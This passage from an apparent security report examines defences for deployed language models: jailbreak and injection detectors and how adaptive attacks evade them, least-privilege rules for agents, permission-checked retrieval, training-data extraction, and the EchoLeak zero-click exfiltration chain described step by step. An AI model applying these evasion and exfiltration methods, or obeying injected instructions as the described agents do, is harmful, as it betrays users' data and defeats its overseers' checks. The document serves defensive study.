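Some detectors rely entirely on activations. JBShield measures how strongly a prompt activates a "toxic" concept and a "jailbreak" concept, and flags the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. Its developers reported that no adaptive attacks succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Derya and Sunar could not find the code for that test or a full description of it, so they designed their own.

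Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. The 53.4% covers only the 88 of 100 harmful requests for which the attack produced a candidate, so about 47 of the 100 requests succeeded. JBShield missed these attacks because it raises an alarm only when both of its scores are above their thresholds. The jailbreak score always was, but the toxic score sometimes fell below. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not help. With JBShield's second component, which alters the model's activations to restore refusal, the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

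Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that compares a prompt's alignment with the refusal direction across several layers and token positions. It held their strongest attack to a 7% success rate but required 13 times as much computation. Like JBShield's developers, they tested their own detector against attacks they designed themselves.

Like JBShield, the activation-based detector HiddenDetect is vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that it caught almost none of them. Their own detector, which tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, still caught 85% of adaptive attacks in their test. They also found that detectors too often flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake.

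These failures weaken, but don't refute, Anthropic's argument that its probe is harder to fool because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The attackers in both studies could read the model's parameters and the detector's settings, whereas an outsider attacking Claude can't read either. Anthropic also combines its probe with a separate classifier.

### Screening for injected instructions

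The simplest detector for prompt injection is a list of forbidden phrases. David C advises against relying on one, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection. A phrase list would also block harmless text, such as a security bulletin that quotes a famous attack, and would miss an attack worded as a supplier's polite request to copy in a new address.

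Munirathinam (2026) measured this weakness in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, which evaluates prompt-shield, his own open-source detector. He tested its pattern rules alone on 8,276 attack prompts from three academic benchmarks that he had not used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of indirect injections without such wording. An outsider writing to the office assistant therefore has good reason to leave that wording out.

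Looser matching catches more paraphrases but also flags more harmless text. When Munirathinam added a detector that recognises similar wording, false positives on 339 harmless prompts rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. An attacker who knew how that detector scored words reduced its detection rate from 19 in 20 to zero. Another of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, also dropped to zero detections on 20 inputs adapted to evade it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. Because the attacker targeted only one detector, this is weak evidence of how the full set would perform against an attack on all of them.

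Trained classifiers handle paraphrase better, but adaptive attackers have also bypassed PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. Prompt injections are also harder to classify than requests about weapons chemistry. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it, but "please send the invoice to this address" may be a routine request or an attempted theft, depending on the context.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

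Suppose a company screens a million prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile, with a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. It catches 950 of the 1,000 hostile prompts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which makes 9,990 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.7\%.$$

A security team that investigated every alarm would find nothing hostile in about ten of every eleven.

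This effect is hard to see in published tests where attacks make up a far larger share of prompts than they do in deployment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use equal numbers of hostile and harmless prompts and report that their detector catches 95% of jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate. The table applies that detection rate to a million prompts under different assumptions.

| Share of prompts that are hostile | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
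|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 9.5 | about 500 | 1.9% |

The 0.05% rows use the refusal rate of Anthropic's 2026 system as the false positive rate. That rate counts all refused traffic, including any real attacks, so the actual false positive rate may be slightly lower. Even so, if only 1 prompt in 100,000 is hostile, nearly all the alarms are false.

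The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after it. Anthropic's probe can acceptably flag 5.5% of traffic because a flag only triggers a second check. When a request to Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, triggers the cybersecurity classifier, the weaker Opus 4.8 handles it, so a programmer with an innocent question gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. False alarms do more damage when users don't know about them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after hiding Fable 5's safeguards concerning the development of advanced language models, and decided to make them visible.

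An average rate also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the classifier may often block harmless questions from a chemist while never affecting most users.

### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

One view is that classifiers fail in principle, because there are endless ways to phrase a request and a patient attacker will eventually find one that the classifier misses. The attacker can then share it. The record so far fits this view. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI jailbroke every leading model it tested. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks, and that probably no developer can achieve perfect resistance today. A classifier that checks one exchange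 at a time can also miss misuse that a user has split into harmless-looking requests.

The other view is that a safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. Davies reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. On some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, and Davies credits the large gains to targeted investment such as separate classifiers. The extra hours deter casual misuse but would hardly stop a well-funded group.

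Partial protection may also help more than it seems to when the attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues' best red-teamer got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If making a weapon took ten steps, and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten would be $0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can look up some of them elsewhere. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, which is why Anthropic worries about it most.

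Classifiers are much more useful when the company also bans accounts that are flagged repeatedly. AISI's attack on Anthropic's system took 660,000 queries. If the classifier had flagged half of them, and the company had banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. AISI says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned, and it recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic as well as judging each exchange. Monitoring can also require keeping customers' data, which a company with confidential mail may not accept. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

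Classifiers also work better when the category of harm is narrow. Few people have an honest reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, but programmers look for security flaws in their own code every day. Fable 5 shows how hard it is to use classifiers for cybersecurity. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that a new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would let through only requests in this "safety margin". Anthropic reports that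 the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than Opus 5.

On this evidence, classifiers are worth using for a few severe and narrow kinds of harm, on services where the developer can monitor traffic and ban accounts. An attacker can run an open-weight model without the classifier. Bans also don't help much against indirect injection, because the flagged account belongs to the victim, and an attacker who sent the injected instructions by email can send them again from a new address.

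The employee's scam letter is a harder case because it looks much like an ordinary payment reminder, so a strict classifier would block both. If the company finds out, it can at least suspend his account.

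## Least privilege for agents and their tools

A hostile email that fools the office assistant can do no more damage than the assistant's tools and permissions allow. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving an assistant more power than its job requires, and the category rose to third place in its 2026 list. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused that output.

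### Too many functions, permissions or decisions

OWASP traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. In its example, a company wants an assistant that only summarises incoming mail, but the developer installs a ready-made mail tool that can also send. A hostile email then gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Any one of these changes would prevent the theft:

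- Functionality: use a mail tool that can only read.
- Permissions: connect to the mail service with a read-only credential, so that the service refuses to send even if the tool asks it to.
- Autonomy: have the user review every draft and press "send".

Developers can easily leave in a function they meant to remove. OWASP mentions plugins that a developer tried out, replaced and never uninstalled. An open-ended tool is worse, because one that runs any command can do almost everything the computer can. A read-only credential guards against both mistakes, since the mail service enforces it. A read-only credential can still be too broad, as when a tool for reading one user's documents connects through an account that can open everybody's.

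### Smaller losses from the same attack

Let $q$ be the probability that the assistant obeys a hostile email, $A$ the set of action sequences its permissions allow, and $L(a)$ the loss from sequence $a$. If an email that the assistant ignores does no harm, then

$$\text{expected loss per hostile email} \le q \times \max_{a \in A} L(a).$$

Least privilege makes $A$ smaller, so the worst possible loss falls or stays the same. It barely changes $q$, because the model still reads the same hostile text and is just as easy to fool.

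Suppose $q$ is 0.2%, a leak of the bank details would cost £500,000, and the worst a read-only assistant can do is spoil a summary, which would cost £50. Removing the ability to send lowers the bound from £1,000 per hostile email to 10p. If someone then finds an attack that always works, the bound for the read-only assistant rises only to £50. David C recommends planning for that case, and equates the impact of an injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

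Test scores can hide this distinction. If the attacker's goal in a test is to send an email and the assistant cannot send email, the measured attack success rate is zero, even if the model tried to obey every time.

### Three rules for what to withhold

Least privilege alone does not determine which permissions the office assistant should have, because answering a supplier's question about an invoice requires reading the message, searching the files and sending a reply. Three more specific rules address such combinations of permissions.

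The privilege-drop rule, which David C quotes from Willison and Bista, applies when a model processes information from some party: "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". The wording covers one party, but the assistant's context window holds the words of several people. A cautious extension keeps only the permissions they all share:

$$P_{\text{assistant}} = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n,$$

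where $P_i$ is the set of permissions that the author of the $i$-th text has. The rule takes away tools, not information. If the assistant looked up the bank details before opening the email, they are still in the context window, and any remaining way to send text out could leak them.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, tells users never to combine three capabilities in an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent can leak data through many routes besides email, such as requesting a web address, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack against Antigravity, Google's programming tool (Willison, *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). Tiny text on a web page led the agent to collect passwords and code, then send them out by opening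 a malicious site in a browser. When researchers report such leaks, vendors usually fix them by blocking the route the data took out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of the following properties within a session, meaning the life of one context window:

- [A] it "can process untrustworthy inputs";
- [B] it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data";
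- [C] it "can change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously and must be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections. Meta drew on Willison's trifecta and on a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser. The Chromium rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

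Meta's Rule of Two catches more than Willison's trifecta because [B] covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and [C] covers making changes as well as communicating. For example, an assistant that reads outside mail and can wipe the invoice archive violates the Rule of Two, but it doesn't meet the trifecta if it can't send anything. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, agrees that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes the broader rule.

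The privilege-drop rule is usually strictest for text from strangers and can be more lenient for text from colleagues. For example, an assistant that has read only a note from the finance director could keep the director's permissions. The software must then verify who wrote the note, and the sender's address is poor evidence because an attacker may be able to forge it.

### The office assistant under each rule

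Under the privilege-drop rule, the assistant loses access to the shared files and the employee's outgoing mail as soon as it opens the supplier's message. It can summarise the question, but the employee has to look up the invoice and reply herself.

The assistant also has all three parts of the trifecta, so the deployer has to remove one. Meta works through the choices for a nearly identical agent, Email-Bot:

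- Without [A], it reads mail only from trusted senders. New suppliers get no answer, and a colleague's hijacked account can still deliver an injection.
- Without [B], it has no private data or sensitive systems. It can't look up the invoice.
- Without [C], it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Giving up [C] preserves most of the assistant's usefulness, but a list of trusted recipients leaves a gap. The supplier who asked about the invoice would obviously be on the list, so if a thief is writing from the supplier's account, the assistant could still send him the bank details. The employee would catch this by reading the draft carefully before it is sent.

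### What a permitted pair can still do

| Properties kept | Meta's example | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| [A] and [B] | A travel assistant that searches the web, knows the user's details and asks before booking | A planted page misleads the user, who acts on the answer |
| [A] and [C] | A research assistant that browses the web without private data | A planted page makes the agent send spam or fill in forms on other sites |
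| [B] and [C] | A coding agent that reads only vetted sources and can change internal systems | The agent makes a costly mistake or obeys a dishonest employee |

With [A] and [B], the user can end up carrying out the attack. If a planted message leads the assistant to report a false account number, the employee may send the payment herself. *Progent* (2025), a system of permission policies for tool calls, excludes attacks that falsify the source of information, since even a person could not spot the change. That is a reasonable limit for a permission system, but the deployer still needs another way to verify account numbers.

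Meta's original diagram labelled all three pairs "safe". Willison publicly disagreed about the pair of [A] and [C], arguing that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm without any private data. For example, if a tidying agent reads outside mail and can delete files from a shared folder but not open them, one injected instruction could make it erase a year of invoices.

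Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system. An agent without [B] can write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sandbox. On this reading, the invoice folder is a sensitive system, so the tidying agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

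Ayzenberg's answer preserves the rule but makes it harder to apply. The deployer must decide which systems matter before counting properties, and a wrong decision makes a dangerous agent look compliant. His definition also concerns harm to the agent's user, but a hijacked browsing agent may harm strangers. Meta itself lists spam, agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve.

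An agent with [B] and [C] can do harm without any outside text. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a company gives an update agent broad permission to write to files on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no authority over the logs, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete them.

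### Credentials, default-deny checks and sandboxes

Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, since an injection could make the model ignore a limit written in its prompt. One method is to issue a credential for each task. The six agencies recommend that these credentials expire when the task is complete, and that any extra rights granted for a subtask end with that subtask. For the invoice question, the assistant could receive a credential that opens one mail thread and one supplier's folder for ten minutes. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can't use that credential to reach the payroll, and a stolen credential soon expires.

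A default-deny check sits between the model and its tools and blocks every call that no rule expressly allows. In simplified form, the office's policy might be:

```
allow read_email(message)     if message.thread == task.thread
allow search_files(folder)    if folder == task.supplier_folder
allow send_email(to, files)   if to == task.supplier and files == []
deny  everything else
```

A call to send the bank details to an unknown address fails no matter how the attacker words the email. The check must run on every call, not just at start-up. The last "allow" rule blocks attachments but doesn't inspect the message, so the assistant could still put the bank details in a reply to the supplier.

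The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five places to apply least privilege: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what arguments the call contains, how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent. For example, hiding the payment tool limits which tools the model can see, and capping payments at £100 limits the arguments.

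Checks on arguments work badly for open-ended tools, because a program can delete a file or contact a website in countless ways. The deployer can instead run these tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the files and network connections the task needs. Meta's research assistant runs its browser in one, without the user's saved logins. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a similar "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's credentials. A hijacked agent then can't use the employee's bank account unless it escapes the sandbox or the employee logs in for it.

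### What tests add to the design argument

If every tool call passes through a correctly written check, a forbidden call won't run, whatever the model outputs. This follows from the design, so nobody has to measure attack success rates to establish it. Developers still need tests to find bugs, gaps in the policy, and ordinary tasks that the limits make impossible.

Models are poor at restraining their own use of privileges. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models in two kinds of agent, with 500 attack cases for each combination. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average against agents that chose one step at a time, and 79.05% against those that planned first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, though four models are too few to establish a trend. Training can help a little. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for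 Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority a task needs, which reduced excess use by 6.99 percentage points in a 400-task study. They present this training as a supplement to permission checks and sandboxes.

Checks outside the model do much better. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls and tests them in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Without the checks, attacks on two models succeeded 44% to 47% of the time in the bank and 59% to 71% in the Slack workspace. With the checks, none of the attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful in those two workplaces had carried out a malicious action. Across all four workplaces, only three of the attacks counted as successful had done so, all in the travel agency.

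That count left out some harm. Attackers diverted bank payments to payees the policy already recognised, and in nine office cases one of the models carried out deletions the attacker ordered. In one of the three travel attacks, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy did not forbid. An attacker who knew the policy could target such gaps.

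AgentDojo's score can also overstate the harm. It gave attacks on one model a 10.5% success rate in its Slack tests, although the checks had let no malicious call through. *Progent* identifies one reason. For at least one attack goal, AgentDojo counts the attack as successful if the malicious call appears in the agent's record, even if the software blocked the call.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a test better suited to least privilege. In 609 AgentDojo cases, it inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than trying to fool the model. This sets $q$ to 1 and tests only the enforcement. Some attacks fail even without a defence, for example because the agent hasn't yet read the data to be stolen. The paper attributes four of the remaining enforcement failures, or 22%, to a missing entry in the policy's list of combinations. Rules for individual calls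 can miss such cases because reading a contract and sending an email may each be harmless but together leak the contract.

### The cost in completed tasks

To remove unnecessary permissions, a deployer has to know which ones are necessary. Logs are a poor guide, because an agent may often use a tool that it could do without. *PRISM* (2026) instead takes tools away and measures the effect. For a single tool $t$, its measure of necessity amounts to

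$$N(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ available}) - P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ removed}).$$

One study tested selected sets of tools and trained a model to predict the results for the others, with 88.7% accuracy. The study then grouped tasks into roles and gave each role limited permissions. This cut permissions per role by 78.3% and reduced the "blast radius", the damage a compromised agent could do, from 100% under full permissions to 15.9%. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks under these limits, though some of the failures would presumably have occurred even with every tool available.

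How much usefulness is lost depends a good deal on the design. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) proposes SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control, a set of central rules that the agent can't change. SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT, an earlier system, lost up to 34% in task success and wrongly blocked up to 20% of harmless actions in tasks with several tools. SEAgent's developers made this comparison, and the field has no agreed way to check it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends reporting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

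### Agents that need all three capabilities

The obvious objection to the trifecta and the Rule of Two is that they forbid the agents people most want. An email assistant, for example, needs all three capabilities because it has to read outside mail, open company files and send replies. McKerchar, writing for the security vendor Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, reports that agents in companies often have all three already. Employees can also create the combination themselves, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to add a web browser to an assistant that was safe without one. Willison warns that vendors can't protect users who mix tools this way.

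Defenders of the rules reply that a job may need all three capabilities, but not at the same time. Meta describes an agent that browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. Because the web text is still in the agent's context window, the deployer would also have to remove the agent's ability to change those systems, or an injected instruction could make it delete records.

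A deployer can also narrow a capability instead of removing it. Meta's travel assistant may visit only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, because an agent can hide stolen data in an address it constructs itself. This works well when someone can list the permitted destinations in advance. Some newer systems write the permissions for each task from the user's request, so the deployer doesn't have to anticipate every task. But a request like "deal with this email" does not specify what the assistant may do, and a manipulated request could lead the system to grant broader permissions than the user intended.

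Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background work in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that oversight agents, models that check another model's actions, might eventually give the approval instead. Adaptive attackers have already bypassed many model-based filters, so oversight agents are not yet the "reliable means of validation" that the rule requires. A company that wants its assistant to handle all the overnight mail unattended must therefore either restrict whom the assistant can write to and what it can read, or accept that one malicious email could expose the bank details.

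## Access control on data, output and usage

The office assistant needs access controls on records as well as limits on its tools. It searches the company's files for all staff, but an intern is not allowed to read everything the finance director can. If the intern asks what the director earns, these controls have to keep the payroll file out of the answer.

### Checking permissions before retrieval

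In their 2026 guidance, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend using the company's existing permission system to restrict each search to what the user may see, and filtering the results before the model receives them. An agent working for an employee shouldn't be able to open a record that she can't open in the ordinary application. They advise against relying on a system prompt that tells the assistant to reveal each file only to people who may see it. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". With only a prompt as protection, the software would still put the payroll file in the context window and rely on the model not to disclose the salary.

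Document search for language models usually turns each passage, and the user's question, into a list of numbers. It returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Closeness reflects similarity of meaning and has nothing to do with who may read a passage, so the software has to add that condition. With a permission check, the passages that reach the context window are

$$C(u, q) = \operatorname{top}_k \{\, d \in D : u \in \text{readers}(d) \,\},$$

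where $D$ is the whole collection, $q$ is the question from user $u$, and $\operatorname{top}_k$ picks the $k$ passages closest to $q$. The intern is not among the payroll file's readers, so $C$ is the same whatever salary the file contains. However he words the question, the search cannot give the model the figure. An instruction in the prompt offers no such guarantee, because the salary is already in the context window and he can keep trying new wordings.

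An access check has to use the employee's permissions rather than the assistant's. AWS traces the risk of leaks between customers to agents that run under a single service account with broad access. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes a newer AWS design in which software verifies the user's login before the request reaches the agent, then passes the user's authorisation on to the databases. A customer-records system such as Salesforce can then apply its own sharing rules and return only what that person may see.

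A search service with permission filters still depends on the deployer to identify users correctly and, in some cases, to keep permissions current. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes such a filter and warns that it is not a security boundary, because the service doesn't authenticate users. If the deployer's application passes along the wrong name, the service returns the wrong person's documents. For files in Amazon's S3 storage, AWS relies on permission lists that the deployer writes, with no live check. An accountant who moved to sales last week could still retrieve the payroll file if nobody has updated the list.

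If a director asks the assistant for a salary summary and saves it in a shared folder, the summary has the folder's permissions instead of the payroll file's. SC Media also reports OWASP's warning that when companies share one search index, an attacker may be able to infer things about other companies' documents even if users have to log in.

### Why the system prompt should hold no secrets

How much damage hidden context exposure does depends on what the leaked system prompt, tool descriptions or internal policies contain. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training vendor's guide, gives three examples:

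- A tool description contains the password-like key for an outside service. An attacker who extracts the key can use the service directly, without the assistant.
- A support chatbot's prompt contains the code for premium customers. An attacker learns the code, claims to be one and gets their service.
- The prompt reveals only the names and parameters of the available tools. The attacker gains no access, but can now aim an injection at a particular tool.

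The deployer can fix the first two examples in software, but not with better secrecy instructions. The software that calls the outside service should hold the key and add it after the model generates the request. The software should also look up the customer's status from his login instead of relying on what he types. The prompt could then leak in full without exposing a credential or granting a privilege. In the third example, some exposure is unavoidable because the model needs information about its tools, but SecureFlag recommends showing it only the tools that the task requires.

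### Data the model memorised in training

File permissions cannot protect data that is already in a model. If a company fine-tunes a model on its payroll records, some salaries may end up in the model's parameters, which don't record who is allowed to see them.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, show how much text a model can retain. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation and kept asking for more. When a model refused, they varied the spelling and layout of the request until some version worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that nearly matched the book and came in the right order.

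Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 258 variations of the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% and Grok 3 produced 70.3% without any jailbreak. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 variations and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that an open model was known to have memorised. Developers have since released newer models, but the method still worked on some of the tested systems in December 2025.

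A private record, such as a former client's telephone number, is probably at less risk of extraction than a famous novel, because it may appear only once in the training data while the novel may appear many times. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that extraction becomes easier as models get larger and as a text is repeated more often in the training data. It also cites attackers who extracted rare and sensitive sequences from a model they could only query, so rare text is still at risk.

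Tests for memorisation can also exaggerate it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that a capable model will repeat text from its prompt even if it never trained on that text. The paper recommends comparing results on the training data with results on similar text from outside it. A company that has fine-tuned a model on client records could test it on real telephone numbers and on invented ones. If the model completes both equally often, the test has not shown memorisation. Ahmed and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they supplied only a book's opening words and got back thousands more.

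Deployers are safest fine-tuning a model only on records that all its users may see. Other records can stay in a database, where the software can check permissions at each request and deleting a record removes it from later searches.

### Treating the model's output as untrusted

The assistant's answer can be dangerous even when it contains nothing secret, because other programs display it or act on it. An outsider whose email the model has read may have influenced every word. Deployers should therefore handle the output as they would handle text typed by a stranger. What that involves depends on where the text goes, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives different advice for each destination:

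- Browser: text that looks like page code can run as code. The software should escape it, which means replacing special characters so that the browser displays the text instead of running it.
- Database: the model can supply a value, such as a supplier's name, for the empty slot in a parameterised query. The software should not directly run SQL that the model has written.
- Shell, the program that runs typed commands: the model's text should never go there directly. A deployer can instead write a few fixed commands and let the model choose among them.

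A coding agent can't follow the last rule, since its job is to write programs and run them, and so it needs a sandbox.

Escaping also doesn't prevent data from leaking through an ordinary link or image. To display an image from another site, a browser requests the image's address from that site, and the address can contain stolen data. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on output handling now covers programs that load such outside material automatically. In the best-documented case, an employee's browser did this while displaying output from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

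### EchoLeak, link by link

Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal that data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they told Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its fix in May. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' account of the attack:

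1. The attacker sends an email whose instructions seem to address the recipient and never mention AI. Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The email covers many routine office topics. When the employee later asks Copilot about one of them, the search retrieves part of the email, and the context window also holds her private data.
3. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information it can see and writes it into the address of an image. Copilot has a filter that removes outside links and images, but the filter misses an alternative way of writing them.
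4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Copilot's page has a list of sites that the browser may load images from. The attacker's site isn't on it, but a Microsoft Teams service is, and that service fetches other web addresses on request. It passes the request, with the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

The employee never clicks anything. The email also includes an instruction not to cite it, so nothing in Copilot's answer shows her where the instructions came from. According to Ravia, Microsoft said no customers were affected.

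Breaking any one link would have prevented the loss. The table gives a control for each and what it would cost.

| Link in the chain | Control that would have broken it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email enters the search | Search outside mail only when the user selects a message | Copilot can't use new outside mail unprompted |
| The model reads it alongside private data | Keep outsiders' text and private data in separate context windows | Questions that need both take more work |
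| The answer contains an image address with stolen data | Remove all outside images and links from the finished page | Users lose some useful links |
| The Teams service forwards the data | Allow images only from sites that can't forward requests | Developers must examine every site on the list |

The last two controls in the table interfere least with normal use, because few answers about office work need an image from an outside site. The table omits permission checks at retrieval because they would not have helped. Copilot was searching on behalf of an employee who was allowed to read the data.

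Two of the safeguards that failed, the link filter and the list of image sites, were deterministic controls, meaning rules enforced by ordinary software. Such software can enforce a rule perfectly and still let an attack through if the rule is too narrow or too permissive. The filter checked the model's raw text, but the browser acted on the page built from that text. A filter on the finished page would catch an external image however the model had written it.

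Ravia calls the attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent, and instead recommends guardrails that detect such violations. Aim developed such a product. Detection might catch attacks that don't need an outbound request, such as a planted message that misleads the employee. For preventing data theft, though, EchoLeak is a stronger argument for blocking outbound requests, which doesn't require anyone to recognise a hostile email. Willison (2025) notes that a dozen products had already leaked data through links in a similar way.

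### Limits on consumption

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends a quota on how many requests one source can make in a given period. For an agent, a count of requests is a poor measure of cost, because the model rereads its growing context window at every step. If every step adds $a$ tokens, the model processes

$$a + 2a + \dots + na = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ steps. With 2,000 new tokens per step, a five-step task uses 30,000 tokens and a fifty-step task uses 2.55 million, which is 85 times as many for ten times the steps. Providers can reduce the cost of rereading the same text, which narrows the gap.

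Besides its token-based spending caps, OWASP recommends circuit breakers, which stop an agent when it exceeds a set limit. If the company has only one monthly budget for all staff, an attacker can use it up in a day and leave everyone without the assistant until the next month. Separate caps for each task and each employee limit the damage. The task cap also stops a long, pointless job triggered by a hostile email, whose sender has no account to cap.

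### Copying a model through many accounts

Limits on usage are also the usual defence against copying a model through its interface. The copying is done by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

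| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in training |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training examples of reasoning as well as answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

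All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three developers had responded publicly.

A limit on each account does little to stop copying spread across many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. A strict limit of 50 exchanges a day would frustrate that programmer, yet 20,000 accounts could collect 16 million exchanges in 16 days. Anthropic describes one reseller of access that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.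 When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

A provider can do better by looking for accounts that act together. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts sharing payment methods and sending similar prompts at coordinated times. Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are suspicious even if each looks harmless alone. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for the account types that fraudsters exploited most, including those for education and start-ups. These checks make new accounts harder to open, so a copier can't get around a per-account limit as easily by opening more of them.

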